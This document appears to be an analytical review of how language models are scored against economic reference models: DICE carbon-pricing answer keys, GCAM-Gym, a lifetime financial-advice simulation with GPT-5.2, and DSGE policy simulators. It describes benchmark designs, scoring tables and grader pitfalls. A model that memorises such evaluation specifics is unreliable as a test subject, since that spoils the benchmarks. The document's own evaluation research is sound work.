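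Smith, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2023), in *Climate uncertainty impacts on optimal mitigation pathways and social cost of carbon*, put FaIR into DICE-2016 and ran it with 1,001 sets of climate parameters, all consistent with observed warming. With Nordhaus's discounting, the social cost of carbon had a median of $26 and a 5–95% range of $15 to $44. The economic assumptions were the same in every run, so this threefold range comes from uncertainty about the climate.

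Smith and colleagues also looked for discounting assumptions that would make the Paris temperature targets optimal. The median rose to $439 for staying well below 2°C, and to $1,759 for returning to 1.5°C after overshooting it. They chose these assumptions only to reach the targets and say that the assumptions need not make economic sense. For 1.5°C, they set δ at 0.12% and η at 0.12. With an η that low, an extra dollar is worth 92% as much to someone twice as rich, which hardly anyone who worries about inequality would accept. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the $1,759 from DICE as a rival estimate of the damage.

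Limits on how fast emissions can change also matter. DICE-2016 doesn't allow emissions to go below zero until 2160, while Smith and colleagues allow it soon after 2040. Barrage and Nordhaus call a 1.5°C limit infeasible without unrealistic cuts or a collapse in output. Whether a language model is right to call the target impossible therefore depends partly on the reference model's cap on μ, the emissions control rate.

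The length of a model's time step can change the answer key. Early versions of DICE used ten-year steps, which Cai, Judd and Lontzek found raised the optimal carbon tax by up to roughly 50% compared with yearly steps. An answer key of $60 might have been $40 with yearly steps, and a language model that gave the better answer would have been marked wrong. DICE now uses five-year steps. A tester should shorten the step until the answer barely changes, and set the marking tolerance no tighter than the change that remains.

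The units are also easy to confuse. Some economists quote the social cost of carbon per tonne of carbon and others per tonne of carbon dioxide. A tonne of carbon dioxide contains only 12/44 of a tonne of carbon. *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon* (2024) reports that raising the rate of pure time preference by one percentage point lowers published estimates by $112 per tonne of carbon, or about $31 per tonne of CO2.

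### Two views of the discount rate

Nordhaus takes the descriptive view that the discount rate should match how people and markets behave. Barrage and Nordhaus choose δ and η so that DICE reproduces observed interest rates and returns on capital. When market rates fell, they lowered δ from 1.5% to 1% and raised η slightly, which reduced the average discount rate for this century from 4.2% to 3.9%.

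The argument for discounting at market rates of return is that money spent on cutting emissions could be invested elsewhere. If a dollar invested in factories or schools earns 4% a year and a dollar spent on cutting emissions earns 2%, choosing the emissions cuts leaves people in 2100 poorer than they could have been. Proponents also argue that a very low rate of pure time preference (δ) implies that today's generation should save far more than any society does, and that a government acting on it would be imposing a philosopher's preferences on its citizens.

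On the prescriptive view, the discount rate is a moral choice that can't be left to markets. In his 2007 review for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern set pure time preference at about 0.1% a year, keeping it above zero mainly because humanity might not survive. Welfare a century away then counts for about 90% of welfare today, compared with 22% at the 1.5% used in DICE-2016. Stern's supporters point out that people born in 2100 take no part in today's markets, so interest rates reflect only how the living treat their own futures. The argument about factories also assumes that someone will invest the money and give the proceeds to the people harmed by warming, but nobody has set up a fund to do this.

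The two sides are partly answering different questions. A market rate is good evidence about what a government gives up by spending money on climate policy, but weak evidence about how much the welfare of people not yet born should count. A descriptive economist can fairly reply that a planner has to know what the government would give up before acting on a judgment about future people's welfare.

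Surveys show more agreement than this dispute suggests. Drupp and colleagues asked more than 200 specialists, mostly economists, for the risk-free rate they would use for long-run public projects and, separately, for the terms of the discounting formula. Cai reports that the rates they gave had a median of 2%, a mean of 2.27% and a standard deviation of 1.62 percentage points. More than three-quarters of the respondents found 2% acceptable. Nesje and colleagues later surveyed philosophers, who also supported about 2%.

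The economists and philosophers both arrive at 2%, but for different reasons. *Meta-emulation* (2025) reweights published estimates of the social cost of carbon to match each group's views on pure time preference (δ). The economists' views raise the median by $21 per tonne of carbon (about $6 per tonne of CO2) and the philosophers' by $56 (about $15), so the philosophers favour a lower δ. The two groups largely agree on η. Unless they also expect different growth, the formula alone can't explain how both arrive at 2%, and some respondents must have considered factors it leaves out.

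The surveys' 2% isn't directly comparable with the 3.9% in DICE-2023 either. The respondents gave a rate for benefits that are certain, while Barrage and Nordhaus match their rate to returns that include a reward for risk. A language model's answer that cites "experts favour 2%" against DICE ignores this difference, as may a grader who marks an answer wrong for using 2%.

### Damages beyond the data

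The damage function is the weakest part of the model. Barrage and Nordhaus call it the "thorniest issue" in climate economics. They estimate that 3°C of warming would reduce output by 3.12%. Of this, 1.62 percentage points come from a review of impact studies, 1 point from a study of tipping points, and 0.5 points from their own judgement about everything else. The impact studies generally leave out extreme events, social unrest and the loss of species.

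Critics argue that better statistics won't fix this, because there is no record of a modern economy at 3°C of warming. Economists can measure how output changes in an unusually hot year, but the effects of lasting warming can differ, because people adapt to it in ways they don't adapt to a single hot year, and some harms appear only after long exposure.

It is also hard to tell from a few decades of noisy data whether warming does lasting damage to growth. If warming lowers output by 1% and growth then continues as before, the loss after 80 years is still 1%. If it lowers annual growth by a tenth of a percentage point, the loss by then is nearly 8%. Moore and colleagues find that including lasting damage raises the social cost of carbon by around half.

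Specialists can propose different damage curves that all fit the past. Barrage and Nordhaus test an alternative based on work by Howard and Sterner in which 3°C of warming costs 9% of output, about three times their own figure. Martin Weitzman proposed a curve that resembles DICE's at low temperatures but reaches a loss of 50% at 6°C, compared with 12.5% in DICE-2023. Barrage and Nordhaus caution about using their equation for large temperature increases because they fitted it to estimates between 1°C and 4°C.

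They still defend simple reference models. They argue that a model is meant to give insight into a question, and that copying the world in full would make it less useful for many purposes. A small model can show what matters in the choice between consumption now and consumption later. It is also open to inspection. Anyone who thinks 0.003467 is too low can change it, and running 11 scenarios covering 500 years takes 12 seconds.

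The defence works for conditional questions, but the coefficient still isn't a measurement. A grader who marks down a language model for assuming a 9% loss at 3°C is taking one side in an unresolved scientific dispute.

### What researchers have asked language models

No published study appears to have scored language models' policy advice against DICE itself. The closest is *GCAM-Gym* (Zhang, Tai and colleagues, 2026), which used a much more detailed reference model of energy, land, water and climate. Seven systems set a global carbon price for each five-year period up to 2060. The score subtracted penalties for warming above 1.5°C, cost, unequal emissions between regions and jumps in electricity prices.

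One system, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, chose each carbon price after seeing the results of the last. Its typical best score was −1.045, where higher is better. Random search did better, at −0.918, as did a standard optimisation program with no language model, at −0.708. A controller trained in a simplified simulator set the carbon price at zero every time and also did better, at −0.850.

These figures are weak evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement. It had three attempts per run, while the optimisation program and random search had 24. It did meet the 2°C target in six out of ten runs, which the zero-price controller never did. The test measured cost by carbon tax revenue as a share of output, but most of that revenue is transferred within society, not lost. It also didn't discount the return and counted it only up to 2060, so it left out most of the long-run trade-off.

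In another setup, a language model suggested ten price schedules and a statistical search started from them. This scored −0.847, compared with −0.900 when the same search started from three ordinary points. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

Zhang and colleagues also found software defects in the simulator that could change the recorded temperatures. When they bypassed one faulty check, a policy's final temperature went from −0.66°C to 1.96°C. They say the ranking of the methods remains unresolved until someone repeats the runs on sound software. Oddly, a fixed schedule of carbon prices ended with more warming (2.42°C) than the zero-price policy (2.26°C). This is possible because burning less coal also removes particles that cool the planet, but a tester should explain the result before using the simulator for grading.

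*Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) asked 31 language models directly what a tonne of CO2 costs society. Most answers fell between €50 and €200, below the German Environment Agency's figure of €300. Eleven models gave figures of up to €100, not far from the European Union's average permit price of €73 in 2025.

The question didn't state a discount rate, so a low answer doesn't necessarily mean that a language model underestimates climate damage. The agency's figure assumes a pure time preference of 1%. In an earlier edition of its estimates, lowering that rate to zero raised the figure from $223 to $777. An answer of €100 might reflect a higher discount rate, a lower estimate of damages or an inaccurately recalled permit price, and the researchers didn't allow explanations that would show which. The researchers themselves warn against reading much into these answers.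 On a related question about ecosystems, the same language model's valuation could change by orders of magnitude depending on whether they asked for billions or trillions, which is an error regardless of how one values the future.

A third project, *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation* (2025), has language models score climate policies on several criteria and proposes comparing the rankings with human judgements. It provisionally concludes that such scores could serve as a first draft for people to correct.

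### Scoring against several reference models

A proper study would begin by running the language model's full recommendation, such as a carbon price for every five years to 2100, through several reference models and measuring the welfare loss in each. Obvious candidates are DICE-2016, DICE-2023, the version of DICE with FaIR, and GIVE, the open-source model that Rennert and colleagues built. Their results should not be treated as four independent assessments, since three of the models are versions of DICE. Slower reference models can be included by using surrogates, which are fast approximations trained on their output. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (Scheidegger, 2026) explains how to build them.

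A single year shows how the scoring would work. Let S be the social cost of carbon according to one reference model, and p the price that the language model recommends. The price removes a share μ of emissions. Each tonne removed saves S and costs p/2.6 on average, because the first cuts are cheap. The gain per tonne of original emissions is therefore

μ × (S − p/2.6)

With DICE-2023's backstop price for 2020, μ is (p/695)^0.625. The table shows how far each recommendation falls short of the best one, in dollars per tonne of original emissions. The three columns use values of S from DICE-2016 ($43), Rennert and colleagues ($185) and Moore and colleagues ($283).

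| Recommended price | Loss if S = $43 | Loss if S = $185 | Loss if S = $283 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4.6 | 49.8 | 99.3 |
| $43 | 0 | 20.2 | 52.5 |
| $100 | 3.3 | 6.2 | 26.5 |
| $157 | 11.5 | 0.6 | 11.5 |
| $185 | 17.0 | 0 | 6.7 |
| $283 | 42.2 | 6.3 | 0 |

A price of $157 has the smallest worst-case loss, but it is never the best answer, so a test with one answer key would always mark it wrong. A language model that recommended a similar price and explained that it was hedging between estimates would give better advice than one that simply answered $43 or $283.

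Some prices are worse than an alternative whichever estimate is right. A price of zero produces a larger loss than a price of $43, and any price above $283 produces a larger loss than $283 does. A grader can mark these answers as errors without settling the discount rate or the damage function, provided that the reference models cover the positions specialists hold. If the models left out a serious position, such as counting only domestic damage, a defensible answer could be marked as an error.

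The tester should pair the open recommendation with conditional questions that fix δ, η, growth and the damage coefficient. A language model that fails these questions can't do the calculation, so its open recommendation deserves less trust even when the number looks sensible.

As with Jones's question, the tester should use fresh parameter values. The study should report results for language models that can run programs and for those that can't, since a minister might use either. A model that can download DICE and solve it in 12 seconds will do very well on the conditional questions, which shows that it can set up the problem but doesn't test its unaided judgement. The study should also include simple baselines, such as a constant price and no price at all, and give them the same number of attempts. The zero-price controller in *GCAM-Gym* revealed that doing nothing could outscore GPT-5.6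 Sol.

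## Lifetime saving advice compared with a life-cycle model

*GCAM-Gym* counted outcomes only up to 2060, while *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) followed decisions over whole lifetimes. It simulated 1,000 people who ask OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for financial advice every year from age 22 and follow it exactly, then compared their lives with the best plan in a reference model.

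Unlike public policy, these decisions belong to a household, and the same person gives up the spending and later enjoys the savings, so the dispute over how much future generations should count hardly arises. In other ways the problem resembles public investment, because money set aside now pays off decades later, each year's choice changes what is possible the next year, and nobody knows how wages or markets will turn out. The method needs only a simulated world and a decision-maker whose place the language model can take, so it also works for simulated national economies.

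### Simulating a lifetime of advice

The reference model is a life-cycle model, which calculates how much a person should spend, save and invest at each age. People in it start work at 22 with no savings, cannot borrow, retire at 65 and die by 90. Their wages, job changes and spells of unemployment follow American survey data, and their risk of death follows official life tables. They pay tax on the 2025 federal schedule, and unemployment benefits replace 40% of their earnings. Bonds return 2% a year after inflation, and a diversified stock fund averages 6.4 percentage points more but can lose heavily in a bad year.

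A computer finds the best plan by working backwards from age 89. The best choice at 89 is to spend everything, because in this reference model nobody lives longer and bequests have no value. Knowing this, the computer can work out what a dollar saved at 88 is worth, and then the best choice at 88 for every level of wealth and income. It repeats this step for each earlier age, back to 22.

To replace this plan with GPT-5.2's advice, Choukhmane and colleagues needed realistic questions. They asked 1,000 American adults to write three messages to an AI tool, one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend over the coming year and one asking how to invest. They kept 952 sets of messages after removing those that failed an authenticity check or were off topic.

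One simulated person is 26, takes home $62,223 and has $24,380 saved. The program selects messages written by a respondent of similar age, income and job status, here a 25-year-old who wants to go out more without sacrificing savings. It replaces the respondent's age, pay and savings with the simulated person's. GPT-5.2 suggests keeping an emergency fund of three to six months' expenses, investing perhaps 15–25% of gross pay, and putting $300 to $600 a month in a separate account for fun. A second language model, GPT-5 Mini, converts this advice into spending $44,378, putting $12,445 into stock funds and adding $5,400 to bonds and cash. The simulation then draws a new wage, job status and investment return, and the person asks again at 27.

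The saving rate can depend heavily on how the advice is translated, as the $5,400 shows. That amount equals a year of fun money at $450 a month, the middle of the suggested range. It is also within $5 of what this person would need to bring the emergency fund up to four and a half months' take-home pay. If the $5,400 is fun money, GPT-5 Mini recorded money for going out as saving, and the advice was to save 20% of take-home pay, not 29%.

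The translation rules could also create some of the results. If the advice gives no amount for spending or saving, GPT-5 Mini must assume the person spends all of this year's income, and it leaves existing investments where they are unless the advice includes moving them. These defaults alone would make spending follow income and leave portfolios unchanged. Choukhmane and colleagues therefore ran a version that gave GPT-5.2 all the balances and asked it for numbers directly. The results for spending after a job loss and for portfolios hardly changed, so the translation rules don't explain them.

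The researchers compared the advice with two main benchmarks. One is the optimal plan, run through the same wages, job losses and market returns. The other is GPT-5.2's answer to a better question, which they call the academic prompt. This prompt gives the person's income, job status and balances, along with the tax rules and expected returns. It also specifies that the person is single and doesn't care about wealth after death, and instructs GPT-5.2 to act as an adviser trained in life-cycle planning. If the advice improves with this prompt, the original question was part of the problem.

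### Where the advice agrees with the theory

Following GPT-5.2's advice would move most respondents towards what life-cycle theory recommends. A third of them own no stocks, and in every age group more than 20% have less than $10,000 in financial savings. In the simulation, nearly everyone eventually owns stocks, and virtually everyone has more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. Stocks make up about 65% of savings on average, and the proportion falls after about age 45. Most of the money goes into diversified funds. People who hold individual stocks or assets such as crypto and gold typically keep 2–3% of their wealth in each.

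This comparison makes the advice look better than it should, because the simulated people have followed it perfectly since they were 22. A fairer comparison applies a single year's advice to the respondents' actual finances. Stock ownership then rises by 5 to 10 percentage points, and the average proportion of wealth in stocks rises by about 5 points.

The advice also responds sensibly to what people write. If a message mentions inflation, recession or similar worries, GPT-5.2 recommends a saving rate about 4 percentage points higher and a stock share 2 points lower. Mentions of financial hardship lower the recommended saving rate by about 10 points.

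### Where it departs

GPT-5.2 often recommends round saving rates. Multiples of 10% make up 31% of its recommendations, though this falls to 19% when it gives the numbers directly. In retirement, more than 98% of withdrawals are at or below 4% of savings, a common rule of thumb among financial advisers, while almost nobody in the reference model withdraws so little.

By a rough calculation, someone who retires at 65 with $1 million in bonds earning 2% could spend about $50,000 a year on top of a pension and use up the savings at 89. Withdrawing 4% of the remaining balance each year would instead provide $40,000 at first and less later, and leave about $590,000 unspent at that age.

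GPT-5.2's advice differs most from the reference model after a job loss. Income falls by about half, and GPT-5.2 recommends cutting spending by about as much. In the reference model, spending barely falls because people draw on their savings. This table shows the averages that Choukhmane and colleagues report for each age group. The spending gap is how much less unemployed people spend than employed people of the same age.

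| Age | Stocks (employed), GPT-5.2 | Stocks (employed), reference model | Spending gap, GPT-5.2 | Spending gap, reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–29 | 45% | 86% | 61% | 23% |
| 30–39 | 69% | 97% | 60% | 24% |
| 40–49 | 73% | 82% | 60% | 25% |
| 50–59 | 66% | 67% | 55% | 26% |
| 60–64 | 59% | 57% | 49% | 22% |

The gap between the employed and the unemployed partly reflects other differences between the two groups, which is probably why the reference model has a gap too. But GPT-5.2's gap is more than twice as large at every age. Unemployed people aged 40 to 49 who follow its advice have $488,000 on average and spend $21,500 a year, less than the $22,800 they receive in benefits.

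Portfolios also drift. If stocks rise by 25%, a portfolio that was 60% stocks becomes 65% stocks unless its owner sells some. Under GPT-5.2's advice, the proportion in stocks moves almost one-for-one with these market-driven changes, whereas people in the reference model rebalance every year. An earlier study that Choukhmane and colleagues cite found that real households undo about half the drift. GPT-5.2 tends to advise people on where to put new savings, with little advice about existing savings.

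Much of GPT-5.2's advice resembles that in popular finance books. Choi (2022) surveyed 47 of these books in *Popular Personal Financial Advice versus the Professors*. Of the 47, 28 recommend that everyone build an emergency fund, and 21 recommend a saving rate that doesn't vary with age, usually 10–15% of income. Of the 12 that give a withdrawal rate for retirement, seven choose 4%. Where the books and the reference model disagree, GPT-5.2 mostly agrees with the books, so its agreement with the theory elsewhere is weak evidence that it worked out the answers itself. De Silva gives a similar explanation for the emphasis on saving: many of the texts that a language model learns from contain complaints that people save too little (Blumberg, *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice*, 2026).

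### Recovering the implied preferences

Choukhmane and colleagues also estimated the preferences implied by the advice. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that other researchers have done this with language models' choices in job-search and money-sharing tasks. This is harder with a lifetime of advice, because no formula recovers the preferences from the choices. Choukhmane and colleagues used the simulated method of moments to search for the preferences by trial and error.

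A moment is a summary number, such as the median ratio of wealth to annual income at age 40. The researchers took 324 moments from the simulated lives: the quartiles of wealth relative to income at each age from 23 to 64, and the quartiles of the stock proportion at each age from 23 to 88. They then solved the reference model for about 24,000 combinations of two parameters and calculated the same 324 moments for each. The estimate is the combination whose moments have the smallest sum of squared differences from those of the simulated lives.

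The first parameter is the discount factor, β, which multiplies welfare once for each year of delay. It equals 1/(1 + δ), so a β above 1 means a negative rate of pure time preference. The second is relative risk aversion, γ, which equals curvature (η) in this reference model. β can be roughly inferred from how much people save and γ from how much they put in stocks, though each parameter affects both choices.

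| Language model and prompt | β | Implied δ | γ (= η) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, respondents' prompts | 1.034 | −3.3% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.2, academic prompt | 0.990 | 1.0% | 4.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, respondents' prompts | 1.054 | −5.1% | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, respondents' prompts | 1.032 | −3.1% | 5.3 |

The estimated risk aversion is within the usual range for studies of this kind, but the patience is above it. With a β of 1.034, and leaving aside the risk of dying, a year of welfare at 65 counts for 3.8 times as much as a year at 25. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Terra give similar estimates. Their advice also has the same round numbers, spending cuts after job loss and drifting portfolios, so these patterns aren't unique to GPT-5.2.

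Even with the best-fitting preferences, the reference model puts 86–97% of the savings of employed people under 40 into stocks, compared with 45–69% under GPT-5.2's advice. The scoring method penalizes this gap only lightly because it gives all 324 squared differences equal weight, although their units differ. A gap of one year's income in wealth adds 1 to the total, while a gap of 40 percentage points in the stock share adds only 0.16, so the estimates depend mainly on wealth.

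GPT-5.2's more cautious advice for young people may be better than the reference model's plan. Young people have decades of wages ahead, and the reference model treats those wages much like a safe asset, so its best plan has them take risk in the stock market. Choukhmane and colleagues point out that the best plan would hold fewer stocks early in life if investing had a fixed cost or if wages tended to fall with the market.

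It is also unclear to what extent the estimates reflect a stable preference. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which measures attitudes to risk, checks for stability before estimating anything. Choukmhane and colleagues ran the whole procedure five times on each respondent's prompt. The median standard deviation across runs was about $3,200 a year for recommended spending and 6.5 percentage points for the stock proportion. Most of this variation came from GPT-5.2 writing new advice each time, not from the translation. The academic prompt also moved the implied δ by more than four percentage points. An estimate of −3.3% therefore applies to GPT-5.2 only with a particular set of questions.

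We also can't infer from these figures how GPT-5.2 would judge a public policy. Under the Ramsey rule, a δ of −3.3%, an η of 5.3 and growth of 1.5% give a discount rate of about 4.7%, even though the negative δ alone suggests extreme concern for the future. At that rate, $1 million of damage in a century is worth only about $10,000 today, so spending $100,000 to prevent it would not be justified.

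### Which departures are errors

A grader shouldn't mark the high saving as an error. Respondents rarely mentioned leaving money to their children, but Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that a good adviser may aim high if people usually save less than they are told to. The reference model assumes that everyone follows instructions exactly. It also leaves out large one-off costs such as a wedding or a child's university fees, which Choi gives as a reason steady spending is a poor guide in practice.

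The results from the academic prompt suggest that some of GPT-5.2's apparent patience doesn't reflect its values. When the prompt ruled out bequests, stated the expected returns and asked for professional advice, the implied δ rose to an ordinary 1%. GPT-5.2 may have been filling gaps in the respondents' questions with cautious assumptions. The academic prompt made all these changes at once, so a useful next test would add them one at a time.

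Halving one's spending after a job loss is much harder to defend, and the preferences that best explain GPT-5.2's saving advice make it look worse. Suppose a household normally spends $50,000 a year, loses $25,000 of income for one year and has ample savings. It can spend $25,000 that year, or draw on its savings and spend $48,750 a year for 20 years. Without interest or discounting, the first choice reduces welfare by 1.4 times as much as the second if η is 1, twice as much if η is 2, and eight times as much if η is 5.3, the value that best fits GPT-5.2's own advice. With η at 5.3, the ratio is still nearly six after including the patience implied by that advice, which gives later years more weight.

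The reference model leaves out some reasons that real households cut spending when they lose a job, such as no longer paying for commuting or lunches at work. *Consumer Spending During Unemployment* (Ganong and Noel, 2019) used bank records from 182,000 American households and found that spending fell by 6% when unemployment began, by less than 1% a month while benefits lasted, and by 12% when benefits ran out. An earlier draft, *How Does Unemployment Affect Consumer Spending?* (2016), attributed only a quarter of the initial fall to work-related expenses, which is 1.5 percentage points, compared with the cut of roughly 50% that GPT-5.2 recommends.

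Choukhmane and colleagues describe GPT-5.2's cut as consistent with this evidence, but the two match only in direction. Some households in the bank records may have had a second earner, which would reduce their need to cut back, but the difference in size is still very large. The behaviour of real households also doesn't show that cutting back is wise. The end of benefits is predictable, and Ganong and Noel found that people who plan ahead would have saved for it, even if they couldn't borrow. The pattern fits a population in which some people are short-sighted or give too much weight to the present. These people cut back because they have little saved, which isn't true of someone with $488,000.

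Limited willpower is a better excuse for advising people not to draw on their savings when income dips. One book that Choi quotes warns readers never to put themselves in a position where they can do so. Such a rule might protect people who would otherwise never save. But GPT-5.2 mentions emergency funds or other ready cash in 84% of its answers, and these funds are meant for emergencies such as losing a job. Advice to build an emergency fund but not use it after a job loss is hard to justify under any preferences.

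The design of the study may exaggerate the mistake, however. When simulated people lose their jobs, the program starts drawing their messages from unemployed respondents, who may well have had little money. A simulated person with half a million dollars could therefore be asking for advice in the words of someone who is struggling. One check added the correct balances to the message but left those words in place. The academic prompt removes them, and spending then falls by less and recovers sooner, but it still falls by more than in the reference model. This suggests that the error is real, although its size is uncertain.

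The other departures are easier to defend. People can't be sure they will die by 90, so slow withdrawals insure them against outliving their savings. But GPT-5.2 recommends faster withdrawals with the academic prompt, which suggests that this risk alone doesn't explain why it applies the 4% rule. Round saving rates are easy to remember and may do little harm. Portfolios drift even with the academic prompt, but rebalancing can mean paying tax, because American investors usually owe it when they sell at a profit outside a retirement account. The reference model taxes gains every year whether or not anyone sells, so rebalancing adds no tax there.

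### How the wording changes the advice

Textbook problems state everything needed for the answer. *STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 language models on multiple-choice microeconomics questions, and OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest on every element tested. People asking for advice supply much less information. "Regular people are not writing their prompts the way a finance professor is," Choukhmane told Vereckey in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*. In Choukhmane and colleagues' survey, the average description of a person's finances was 43 words long, and only 34% gave a dollar amount.

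To measure the effect, the researchers repeated the simulation with messages from one group of respondents at a time, keeping wages, job losses and market returns the same. Simulated wealth at age 60 was $100,000 (5.7%) lower with messages from people who had not recently used AI for financial advice than with messages from people who had, mostly because GPT-5.2 recommended that they save less. Wealth was $46,000 lower with messages from people who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong, and $60,000 lower with messages from women than with messages from men, in both cases mainly because of a lower proportion of stocks.

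The reference model would give the same plan to two people with the same age, income, job and savings, however they phrased their questions. Some differences in a language model's advice may still be justified, since a good adviser would consider any sign in a message that its writer dreads losing money or wants to retire early. But advice may also differ only because an inexperienced person left out a fact, and comparing groups can't distinguish these differences from the justified ones.

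To separate the effect of stated gender from the effect of what women and men wrote, the researchers randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to the 83% of prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender. In a single year, the recommended share in diversified stock funds was 1.5 percentage points lower for women's prompts labelled as women's than for men's prompts labelled as men's. About 1 point of this gap came from what women and men wrote, and about half a point from the label. Labels for race had almost no effect, although the researchers caution that names or dialect might have one.

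Foltyn and Olsson, in *The Worth of a “Wo”* (2026), found a similar gap when they changed only "man" to "woman" in prompts to 33 language models. The recommended share in stock funds fell by 1.8 percentage points. Giving more information about the investor narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

These effects are small compared with the typical 6.5-point variation in GPT-5.2's answers to the same person. But random variation largely cancels out over 40 years of questions, while the effect of a consistent tilt away from stocks compounds. Whether the tilt is an error depends on its cause. Women live longer on average and may face different income risks, so Choukhmane doesn't think advice to men and women has to be identical. He wants language models to state such inferences openly so that users can correct them.

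## Tax, pension and interest-rate decisions in simulated economies

The simulated savers in Choukhmane and colleagues' study took wages and markets as given, but a government's decisions change the economy it governs. If it cuts income tax, people may work longer and firms may invest more, so the government faces a different economy when it makes next year's decision. Researchers test language models on such decisions by putting them in charge of a simulated economy and scoring the results. The score depends on the goals and simulated people the researchers chose, as well as on the language model's decisions.

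### The loop and the loss

Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026), in *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, set out the usual loop. Each quarter the language model sees figures such as inflation and output, and chooses an action, such as raising the interest rate. The simulator then calculates the next quarter:

x(t+1) = F(x(t), u(t), ε(t))

Here x is the state of the economy, u is the action, ε is any outside shock, such as a jump in oil prices, and F stands for the equations of the reference model. The language model then receives the new figures and acts again.

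The score is a quadratic loss, and lower is better:

L = Σ w × (y − y*)²

For each variable that matters, y is the simulated value, y* is the target and w is the weight. The sum covers all these variables over a fixed number of future quarters.

Suppose inflation is 4% and the target is 2%. If the central bank does nothing, inflation stays at 4% and output stays on target. If it raises the interest rate, inflation falls to 3% but output drops 2% below target. With equal weights on the squared gaps from target, doing nothing gives a loss of 4 and raising the rate gives 1 + 4 = 5, so the bank should do nothing. If inflation counts double, the losses are 8 and 6, and the bank should raise the rate. The two losses are equal when inflation has 4/3 the weight of output. A tester can ask a model for this break-even weight, as with a break-even discount rate.

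No economic data can show which weight is right. *Implicit quantile preferences of the Fed and the Taylor rule* (2025) treats a loss of this kind as a description of a central bank's preferences, in which the weights measure how much of one goal the bank would give up for another. Squaring the gaps is also a value choice. It makes one quarter with output 4% below target as bad as 16 quarters with output 1% below, and it makes inflation below target as bad as inflation above target by the same amount. The number of quarters also matters, because nothing after the last one counts.

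### Six simulators and a design without results

Dubey and colleagues connect a language model to six macroeconomic simulators, which they describe as DSGE (dynamic stochastic general equilibrium) models. In such models, households and firms plan ahead while random shocks hit the economy. One of the six is the Smets–Wouters model, a standard tool for studying business cycles, and another is a later variant that adds unemployment. The language model selects a policy lever and the size of the change, within fixed limits, and loses points for an invalid action. It may add a short explanation, but this earns no points.

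To measure an action's effect, the program copies the economy and runs it twice with the same shocks, once with the action and once without. These matched runs are necessary because economies often recover by themselves. In one check of the software, the researchers added an interest-rate shock, and annualised inflation fell from 7.25% to 5.53% by the next quarter. Without a matched run, nobody can tell how much of that fall came from the higher rate. The reward that Dubey and colleagues use in training does not separate an action's effect from the economy's own recovery, because it compares each turn's loss with the previous turn's. They plan to use matched runs for the final evaluation.

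Delay also makes training difficult, because an interest-rate change can take several quarters to work while the reward penalizes large actions immediately. A language model in training may therefore settle on doing very little before it has tried an intervention whose benefits come later. Dubey and colleagues call this an "inaction ravine". They plan to compare two training methods that handle delay differently. PPO learns to estimate how well a run is going at each step, so it can give credit to an early decision. GRPO compares the total rewards of complete runs and gives every decision in a run the same credit. They expect PPO's advantage to grow as effects take longer to arrive.

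They have not yet reported whether any of this works. Their tables for the trained language model, a small version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, contain placeholders instead of numbers. They have measured only whether the simulators run properly and how a few hand-picked actions change the loss.

| Situation | Action | Size | Weights | Loss without action | Loss with action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recession | Cut | 0.05 | Standard | 216 | 219 |
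| Recession | Cut | 0.50 | Standard | 216 | 248 |
| Stagflation | Rise | 0.05 | More on inflation | 334 | 333 |
| Stagflation | Rise | 0.50 | Standard | 369 | 378 |
| Rising costs | Rise | 0.25 | Standard | 2,664 | 2,996 |

Four of the five actions made the score worse. Cutting interest rates in a recession, the textbook response, scored below doing nothing, and a larger cut scored lower still. Dubey and colleagues attribute the low scores to the short horizon, which includes an action's costs but not its later benefits. They also say that in stagflation (high inflation with weak output), whether a rate rise helps depends on the weights. Their two stagflation rows can't establish that, because the second uses a rate rise ten times as large as well as different weights.

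Before they score any language model, testers should check whether doing nothing scores higher than a policy that most specialists would recommend. If it does, a language model may get a high score for being passive.

### When the planning tool also marks the work

Mi, Ming and colleagues built a simulated American economy and report results from it in *Economic World Model* (November 2026). Neural networks trained on household survey records from 2014 to 2018 decide how much people in the simulation spend and work. The researchers chose other parameters so that the simulated economy followed national statistics from 2015 to 2019.

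They then had a language model, a version of DeepSeek Flash, set either taxes or pension rules to try to raise GDP. In one condition, it decided directly. In the other, called simulated look-ahead, it proposed several policies, ran each through the simulator and chose among them. Some runs included a pandemic in 2020 that cut working hours to 88% of what people had planned and lowered productivity. The table shows how much higher hours and GDP were in 2025 with simulated look-ahead than without. The last column follows from the other two.

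| Policy | Pandemic | Hours worked | GDP | GDP per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | No | +13.29% | +8.89% | −3.9% |
| Tax | Yes | +15.28% | +10.29% | −4.3% |
| Pensions | No | +3.10% | +2.05% | −1.0% |
| Pensions | Yes | +4.07% | +2.69% | −1.3% |

These are averages over five paired seeds. A seed fixes the simulation's random draws, and pairing means that both conditions used the same five seeds, so neither had more favorable draws. Using five seeds gives some indication of how much the results vary by chance in this simulator, but doesn't test whether they hold for other language models or other economies.

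Mi and colleagues describe no separate simulator for scoring, so the language model could apparently test its decisions on the same simulator that scored them. This should raise the score even if the simulator is badly wrong about the real economy, because the same errors affect both the planning and the scoring. The 10.29% therefore measures how much access to the simulator improves results within that simulator.

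The comparison still shows that this language model can use a simulator to pursue a stated goal, and that its unaided choices fell well short of the GDP achievable in the simulator. It doesn't show how much the language model contributed to the search. A natural baseline would be a program that tests the same number of random tax schedules and keeps the best, and in *GCAM-Gym* random search beat the language model.

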